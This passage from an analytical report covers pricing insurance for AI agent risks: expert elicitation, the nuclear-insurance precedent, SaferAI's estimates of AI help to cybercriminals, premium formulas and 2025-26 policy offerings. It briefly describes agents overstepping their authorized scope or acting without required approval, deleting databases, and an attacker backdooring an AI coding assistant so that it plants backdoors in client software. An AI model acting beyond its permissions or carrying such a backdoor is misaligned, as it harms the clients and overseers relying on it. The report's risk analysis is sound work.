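Barry Ezell and Andrew Collins, who had defended the use of expert probabilities, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. They also objected that toy examples don't show that the proposed alternative would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't account for facts that only the attacker knows, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their logic is sound, but an insurer can't use it to estimate how large the error usually is. Ezell later recommended simulation games in which one team plays the terrorists and another tests security measures,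 which at least lets the attackers adapt.

The objection is weaker for insurers. Woo points out that a police force needs to know where the next attack will be, while an insurer needs to know the chance of losses across its whole portfolio over months. If a criminal switches from attacking one client to another, the insurer's total losses may hardly change.

The objection has more force when an insurer gives discounts for defenses. Suppose criminals hijack agents at 20 of an insurer's 1,000 clients each year. Half of the clients install a filter that blocks half of the attacks on them, so the insurer expects 15 claims and lowers its prices to match. If the criminals move to the clients without filters, the insurer still gets 20 claims, a third more than it charged for. Analysts who elicit estimates of hijacking should therefore ask experts what attackers would do after a defense becomes common.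 Overreach is less of a problem because no opponent is trying to get around the estimate.

### Did insurers rate nuclear accidents accurately?

Nuclear insurers also had to set prices with almost no past losses to go on. Trout and colleagues count commercial nuclear power among the developments that insurance made possible, partly by pricing the risk. The stronger claim that insurers had accurately assessed the risk of reactor accidents by the 1970s seems to come from Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, written soon after the 1979 accident. Wood, an economist, compared insurers' implicit estimates with the government's and concluded that the insurers' had been more accurate.

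The insurers had not published any estimates. Herbert Denenberg, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, had worked backward from their premiums in 1973, at a licensing hearing for Three Mile Island itself. For the highest layer of cover, they charged $1,000 a year per $1 million, and about 58% of premiums was available for claims:

$1,000 × 0.58 / $1,000,000 = 0.00058, or about 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year.

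Lower layers of insurance cost more, so the same method gives higher probabilities for smaller losses. Wood puts the implied chance of damage on the scale of Three Mile Island, where claims came to $25 million, at 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year. The government's 1975 safety study implied 1 in 33,000. The accident happened after about 500 reactor-years, so the insurers appeared to have underestimated the risk by a factor of about two and the government by a factor of 66.

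One accident is very little evidence, however. One accident in 500 reactor-years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. That casts serious doubt on the government's figure, but premiums that implied 1 in 200 or 1 in 10,000 would also have been consistent with the accident, so it doesn't show that the insurers were accurate.

The later record suggests that the premiums were too high, at least for the reactors that followed. At a rate of one accident of this size per 1,060 reactor-years, the US should have had about four in the roughly 4,300 reactor-years from 1982 to 2024. It had none, and the probability of that at this rate is less than 2%. Safety improvements after Three Mile Island probably explain part of the difference.

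The premiums were also probably not estimates at all. Wood reports that, according to the general manager of the nuclear insurance pools, no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. The 1 in 1,700 figure is therefore that minimum price converted into a probability. Wood also acknowledges that premiums may include extra profit or a reward for taking risk, and that insurers refused to cover the largest accidents at any price. By the time *Price-Anderson Act*, a statement of the insurance industry's view, was published, the pools had also refunded $9.7 million of $12.7 million in premiums.

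The nuclear case shows that insurers can sell limited cover for a new technology without knowing the accident rate, but not that they judged that rate correctly.

### Elicitations on AI and cyberattacks

SaferAI has used structured elicitation to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a pilot study of an attack on a large US company. The model has six parts:

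expected yearly damage = criminal groups × attempts per group × chance of getting in × chance that the malware works × chance of achieving the goal × damage per success

The experts estimated only the fourth part, the chance of success. Professional forecasters in another study had put it at 25% for a group without AI. Murray and colleagues showed the experts five hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark, ordered by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts estimated the chance of success if it were the hardest one the criminals' AI model could solve.

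The researchers invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop, and the researchers then excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the questions. The combined estimates were 30% to 35% with early-2025 models, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. Group A thought that a model able to solve hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that real malware involves many connected problems that isolated exercises don't test. These are the published estimates for the fourth exercise, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours:

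| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the two groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. If the organizers had used only Group A, they would have seen close agreement around 58% and might have mistaken it for strong evidence. An insurer that runs an elicitation should therefore use at least two separate groups. The disagreement also favors the arithmetic mean, because the groups had different theories of how the benchmark relates to real attacks, and one theory may be wrong.

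To see how the gap affects claims, suppose 20 groups each make ten attempts a year, get in 10% of the time, and achieve their goal in 40% of the cases where the malware works. If the malware works 25% of the time, the baseline estimate, the expected number of successful attacks is two a year. Group B's average of 33% raises that to 2.6, and Group A's 58% raises it to 4.7. Disagreement over one of the model's six inputs therefore changes the expected number of losses by a factor of 1.8.

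Murray and colleagues report other weaknesses. The experts had 15 minutes per exercise, and some felt pressure to raise their estimates with each exercise because the exercises kept getting harder. The experts also asked how good the victim's defenses were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the exercise every time or only once. Experts who assumed different answers were estimating different things.

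SaferAI's later method is more thorough but much slower, taking weeks or months. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses at least two rounds of estimates. Its model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies has ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI capability, so every expert has to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons.

To save time, researchers are trying language models as panelists. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) runs a simulated panel alongside a human one, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating such panels. *Scalable Delphi* cites earlier work in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but tended to be too positive. A simulated panel costs little enough to consult every week, but copies of one model do not provide independent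 opinions. Different models can also share errors, as the comparison of more than 350 models described earlier found. Simulated experts are also difficult to test, because a model's training data may have included the answers to the calibration questions.

### Finding and testing experts on agents

Very few people know both how agents fail and how insurers pay claims. Nine participants in SaferAI's pilot agreed to be named, and none of them worked for an insurer. They were reasonable choices for a question about malware, but estimating the insured cost of a deleted database would need other experts. An organizer can divide the work by asking engineers how often agents would delete records and asking claims specialists what each deletion would cost.

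A government exercise could help train people who understand both. Every year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack and requires most insurers that sell the relevant cover to estimate their losses from it. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crash on data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI. Like other stress scenarios, this would help estimate severity but not frequency.

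Experts on agents also tend to read the same reports and work with one another. The nine named participants came from six organizations. The design effect used earlier for agent runs applies here. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, ten experts provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand provide as much as about two. An insurer would learn more from adding one person with access to unpublished incident logs than from adding ten who follow the same news.

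The experts' estimates also go out of date quickly. SaferAI's estimate of 30% to 35% applied to the models of early 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could complete most of the expert-level hacking tasks in the UK government's tests. The study partly solves this problem because the experts gave an estimate for each level of capability, so an insurer can look up the estimate for a new model's level without consulting them again. But the estimates still assume the defenses of 2025, and the study has no estimate for models that can do more than the hardest exercise requires.

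Good calibration questions, which test experts against known answers, may be the hardest thing to find. Murray and colleagues averaged their experts' answers without using any. Such questions are possible in this field, since the publication list in Cooke (2022), *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, includes a 2012 paper on information security risks. For agents, unpublished data would work best. For example, before Anthropic announced the results of its log review, an organizer with access to them could have asked experts how many of the 141,006 runs included a break-in. An insurer could ask similar questions about its own claims.

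Ten such questions would still separate good experts from bad ones only roughly. An overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth just 60% of the time has a 38% chance of missing three or fewer of the ten. Questions that share a cause are even less informative, because one surprise, such as a new kind of attack, could make an expert wrong on all of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence, also based on a design effect.

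A panel could also build a track record by forecasting agent incidents every month. Comparing forecasts of common events, such as new entries in a public database, with the actual counts would soon show which experts are consistently too high or too low. Testing forecasts of rare events would take far longer. Suppose one expert gives a 2% monthly chance of an agent incident that costs insurers more than $100 million, and another gives 0.1%. A year without such an incident would favor the second expert by a likelihood ratio of only 1.26 to 1. Skill at forecasting common incidents is some reason to trust an expert's judgment about rare ones, but forecasting rare incidents may require different knowledge.

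## Turning the evidence into a price

Once an insurer has estimates from logs, tests, scenarios or experts, it still has to combine them into a premium. Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Multiplying severity, probability and exposure gives the expected yearly loss. The next three terms adjust that loss for the client's agents, the client's industry and the chance that one cause will affect many clients. Dividing by one minus the margin adds the insurer's profit.

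### Which evidence feeds each term

The table adds logs, supplier maps and expert estimates to the sources that Trout and colleagues suggest.

| Term | What it measures | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mean cost of an incident | Claims, costs of similar losses without AI, adversarial tests for the worst cases |
| Probability | Incidents per unit of use | Performance tests, agent logs |
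| Exposure | Amount of use | Runs, or usage data from the model provider |
| System | Autonomy, permissions and safeguards | Audits, questionnaires |
| Sector | How costly mistakes are in the industry | Past claims, judgment |
| Accumulation | Chance of one cause hitting many clients | Supplier maps, scenarios, expert estimates |

Suppose a client's agents make 100,000 runs a year and cause 10 incidents per million runs, at $150,000 each. The client should expect one incident a year, so the expected loss is $150,000. The insurer takes off 20% for good safeguards, then adds 20% because the client is a bank and 25% for accumulation:

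$150,000 × 0.8 × 1.2 × 1.25 = $180,000

The formula accounts for profit but not expenses, which the premium also has to cover. If expenses and profit together make up 40% of the premium, the premium is $180,000/0.6, or $300,000.

An insurer can easily count the same evidence twice. If the rate of 10 incidents per million runs came from tests with the client's safeguards switched on, it already reflects them, and the insurer should remove the 20% discount. Errors also multiply, so if all six terms were 50% too high, the premium would be about 11 times what it should be, though in practice some errors would probably cancel.

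An insurer using the system term has to decide how much prices should differ between clients. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied prices by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers often give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Those differences may be too small for agents. Suppose half of an insurer's clients have an expected loss of $1,000 and half have one of $10,000. A single price of $9,167 gives a 60% loss ratio, but the safer clients pay about nine times their expected loss. If they all leave, the loss ratio rises to 109%. Even with a 40% discount, they would pay 5.5 times their expected loss.

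Zhu notes that companies may monitor their agents less once they are insured. An incident rate measured before the policy began could then be too low, which is one reason to have the client pay the first part of every loss.

### Charges for capital and uncertainty

An insurer needs capital to pay claims in a bad year, and the investors who supply it expect a return. The imaginary insurer with 1,000 policies has an average annual loss of $3 million and a 1-in-200-year loss of $12 million, so it needs about $9 million in capital beyond its expected claims. If investors want a 10% annual return, that capital costs $900,000 a year, or $900 per policy. Each $5,000 premium then covers $3,000 of expected claims and $900 for capital, leaving $1,100 for expenses and profit.

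The charge for capital is much larger when clients' losses share a cause. The table uses the earlier common-cause example, in which 1,000 clients have the same expected loss whether their large losses are independent or all happen in the same year.

| | Separate causes | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $14.9 million | $14.9 million |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $19 million | $500 million |
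| Capital beyond the expected loss | $4.1 million | $485 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 10% | $0.4 million | $48.5 million |
| Expected loss plus cost of capital | $15.3 million | $63.4 million |

In the formula, the accumulation term would be about 1.03 with separate causes and 4.3 with a common cause. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, but expect that to change quickly. For new portfolios, Zhu recommends quota-share reinsurance, in which a reinsurer takes a fixed share of premiums and losses.

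The insurer also needs to charge for the possibility that its estimated rate is wrong. One traditional method adds a fixed share, such as 25%, of the standard deviation of the yearly loss. If the insurer knows that the rate is 0.02 incidents per policy-year and each incident costs $150,000, the charge is $168 per policy with 1,000 policies and $53 with 10,000, because random variation averages out. If the rate itself has a standard deviation of 0.01, the charge is $411 with 1,000 policies and $379 with 10,000. It falls much less because an error in the rate affects every policy.

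### What a limit does to a very uncertain estimate

For agents, the uncertainty can be far larger than that. Suppose an insurer knows that a client will make 100,000 runs a year, but can only place the incident rate between 1 and 100 per million runs and the mean cost per incident between $20,000 and $1 million. The client can expect between 0.1 and 10 incidents a year, so its expected annual loss is between $2,000 and $10 million. The last column shows the insurer's expected payout under an annual limit of $1 million, if every incident cost the mean amount.

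| Incidents per million runs | Mean cost | Expected loss | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 | $1 million | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| 10 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 10 | $1 million | $1 million | $632,000 |
| 100 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 100 | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

The limit cuts the top of the range from $10 million to $1 million, so the insurer knows the most it can lose on this client. But it knows no more about the true risk than it did before, and in the last row the client would bear the other $9 million.

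If the insurer bases the premium on the third row and keeps 40% of it for expenses and profit, it charges $250,000. That is far too much for the client in the first row, and only a quarter of what the insurer would pay out in the last row. Nobody would buy the policy at a fair premium for the last row, because the premium would be more than the $1 million maximum payout.

The formula may need a limit on the payout to give a finite price. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also reports estimates that generally imply an infinite mean loss, and in that case the severity term is infinite unless the insurer caps what it will pay.

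### Limits and exclusions for shared causes

The reinsurer Gen Re argues that insurers should handle the largest AI losses through policy wording, because there is no record to estimate their probability from. Its example is an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $15,000 premium and a $2 million limit. Ordinary incidents cost $50 million a year, a third of the $150 million in premiums. But 4,000 of the clients use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker could tamper with its model so that the assistant adds a backdoor to their software. If all 4,000 used up their limits, the insurer would owe $8 billion.

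A special $100,000-per-policy limit on losses from a shared software supplier reduces that to $400 million, or 267% of premiums. Ordinary claims bring the total to 300%. Gen Re chose the figure because many quota-share reinsurance treaties stop paying when losses reach about 300% of premiums. If the insurer didn't know which clients shared a supplier, it could still cap one event at 10,000 × $100,000, or $1 billion.

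The insurer can do this calculation without a probability, but it needs one to price the $400 million it still covers. A 1% yearly chance of the event adds $400 to the expected loss on each policy, and a 10% chance adds $4,000, which is more than a quarter of the premium.

The special limit would also have made the faulty-update scenario less sensitive to its weakest assumptions, including the insurer's guess that only 10% of backups fail. With a $100,000 limit per policy, the loss falls from $8.7 million to about $5.1 million. In the worst version, in which agents damage every affected client's records and half of the backups fail, it falls from $83 million to about $11 million.

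Trout and colleagues recommend going further for now and excluding losses caused by failures at a model provider, including outages and defects in the model. They acknowledge that this exclusion is hard to apply. If an agent deletes a database, the cause could be the model or the way the client set it up, and it is often impossible to tell which without good logs. An insurer that left these losses out of its price because of the exclusion might still have to pay some of them after a dispute.

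### Working backward from prices

If a premium reflects an insurer's expected losses, then an analyst can estimate those expectations from the premium. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, did this for cyber liability insurance. They collected rate schedules that 26 insurers had filed in California and calculated 6,828 prices for an imaginary retailer with $50 million in revenue, each for a different combination of insurer, limit and deductible. They assumed that

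premium = λ × E[min(max(X − D, 0), L)]

where X is the retailer's yearly loss, D is the deductible, L is the limit and λ is a loading for expenses and profit, which they set to 1.

An analyst can use the way the price rises with the limit to estimate how much the insurer expects to pay for large losses. In one of the schedules, the retailer would pay $4,964 for a $1 million limit with a $25,000 deductible. A $2 million limit costs 13.2% more, so the second million costs $655. If that price equals the insurer's expected payment, the insurer expects to pay out about 0.07% of the second million on average ($655/$1,000,000). The third million costs $561, only 14% less than the second, which is consistent with the insurer believing that losses have a heavy tail.

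Woods and colleagues used a computer search to find the loss distribution that best matched each insurer's prices, then averaged the 26 results. They named the combined distribution after a contest in which the average of a crowd's guesses was a good estimate of an ox's weight. It gives the retailer a 2.3% yearly chance of a loss between $100,000 and $10 million, and an expected loss of $428,000.

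The expected loss is much less reliable than the 2.3%. The insurers' basic premiums averaged $7,211, typically for $1 million of cover, so nearly all of the $428,000 must come from losses above $1 million. A single rate schedule raised the average from about $193,000 to $428,000. The curve fitted to that schedule included a small chance of losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, although the schedule's highest limit was no more than $5 million. Prices for cover up to a limit, like claims payments capped at one, contain no information about the size of losses above it.

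### When prices are poor evidence

Even below the limit, a price can depend on much more than expected losses. The basic premiums for this one retailer ranged from $1,196 to $21,084. The policies differed, but an 18-fold range suggests the insurers did not share a good estimate. Underwriters could often adjust parts of the price by 25% either way, so the filed price may not be what clients paid.

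Competition can push prices below expected losses. Woods and colleagues note that an insurer may undercharge on purpose to collect claims data or to balance its other risks. One insurer in their sample cut its price by more than 40% after nine years. Averaging prices across many insurers removes their separate mistakes but not the mistakes they share, such as those that spread when insurers copy each other's rates.

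Prices also move with the market. They rose after the ransomware losses described earlier, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that premiums and loss ratios have since returned to pre-pandemic levels. An analyst who used premiums from the peak would have inferred a much higher risk than one who used premiums from a few years later, and part of the difference would have come from insurers recovering past losses.

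Caution, unlike competition, raises premiums and can lead an analyst to overestimate the risk. Suppose a policy with a $1 million limit costs $20,000, and the analyst assumes a 60% loss ratio. The implied expected payment is $12,000, or 1.2% of the limit. But if the insurer worried that one cause could produce many claims at once and set aside $12,000 of the premium for capital, the expected payment could be only $4,000, a third of the analyst's estimate. As with the nuclear insurers' minimum price, the analyst cannot tell from the premium alone which explanation is correct.

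### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

Specialist AI policies were on sale by 2026, but they offered little cover for a large company. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Munich Re and startups such as Armilla and Corgi among the sellers. Policy limits ranged from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies will need limits 10 to 100 times higher.

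In April 2026, Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized companies, launched a cyber policy with limits of up to $10 million that explicitly covers some AI incidents (Cowbell, 2026). It then announced a separate policy for AI agents, available from January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), this policy covers incidents in which an AI tool goes beyond its authorized scope or acts without a required approval, so it can pay out even when there is no intruder. It also covers usage charges that an agent runs up when it gets stuck in a loop, a cost that most of the severity data described earlier would not include.

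Other insurers were excluding AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard US policy forms, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. It applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. The insurer WR Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, covering any claim arising from the use of AI. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms.

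Cyber insurers mostly kept AI within their policies. Claims Journal reports that QBE, Beazley and MSIG were reviewing their policy wording to account for agents. QBE was improving protection against specific AI risks, and Beazley was developing new coverage. Most cyber insurers were clarifying how existing terms applied, but some executives were discussing exclusions for failures that hit many companies at once and for costly decisions by an agent working as designed.

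That seems to conflict with *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), in which Erin Kenneally says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Both could be true, because many of the exclusions are in general, directors' and professional liability policies. Kenneally's company sells evidence for pricing AI risk, so it benefits if insurers and clients see a gap.

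### Separate cover or part of cyber insurance

If AI amplifies existing cyber risk, as QBE believes, an insurer can price it simply by multiplying the ordinary cyber rate by a factor for AI. Some other cyber insurers also see little need for a separate AI product. In Hurley's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks*, an executive at At-Bay says coverage depends on whether the client had a loss, and one at Coalition asks whether existing policies already cover the risks AI creates.

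Armilla's chief executive told Claims Journal that the harder cases have no conventional attacker. Armilla sells separate AI policies, so it benefits from this argument, but the pricing problem is real. Suppose a client's ordinary cyber losses are $3,000 a year and the insurer adds 20% for AI, or $600. If the client's agents also cause 0.01 overreach incidents a year at $150,000 each, they add $1,500 a year in expected losses. A client with ten times as many agent runs could have ten times that loss, but the 20% charge would stay the same. Insurers therefore need to price overreach based on how much the client uses its agents.

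That does not require a separate policy. Zhu suggests giving AI losses their own yearly limit and agreeing in advance how to divide a loss that involves both a security breach and an agent's mistake. Chaucer and Armilla sell a combined product of this kind. Zhu also recommends recording AI claims by cause from the start, whichever policy pays.

Clients' willingness to pay may also limit what insurers can offer. In a Geneva Association survey that Hurley describes, more than two-thirds of 600 insurance buyers said they would pay at least 10% more for AI cover. On a $5,000 policy, 10% is $500. At a 60% loss ratio, that $500 covers $300 of expected losses, or one $150,000 incident every 500 policy-years. If agents cause such incidents more often, clients would have to pay more or accept less cover.

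### What low limits and exclusions reveal

An insurer may exclude a risk without expecting large losses from it. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims while saying it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions. AIG wanted the option in case claims increased. Munich Re's head of AI insurance predicts that companies will buy back the cover that exclusions remove, so an insurer may also exclude a risk from one policy to charge for it in another.

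Exclusions for provider failures are even weaker evidence of probability, because an insurer could exclude an event whose claims it could not pay, whether it thought the event likely or very unlikely. In Gen Re's example, the $8 billion event would add only $8 million to the expected yearly loss if its yearly probability were 0.1%. Assuming a 60% loss ratio, the insurer could charge for that by raising premiums by around 9%, but it could not pay $8 billion if the event happened.

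Low limits are similarly ambiguous, but the premium for a limited policy provides some information. An insurer that sells $1 million of cover for $20,000 a year and intends to make a profit must expect to pay less than that in claims, so it must think the annual chance of a full $1 million loss is below 2%. We could learn more from prices for several limits on the same policy, as Woods and colleagues did, but those may be hard to get for AI. They used prices that insurers had to file with regulators, whereas Cowbell sells its April policy as a "non-admitted" product, which is generally exempt from rate filing.
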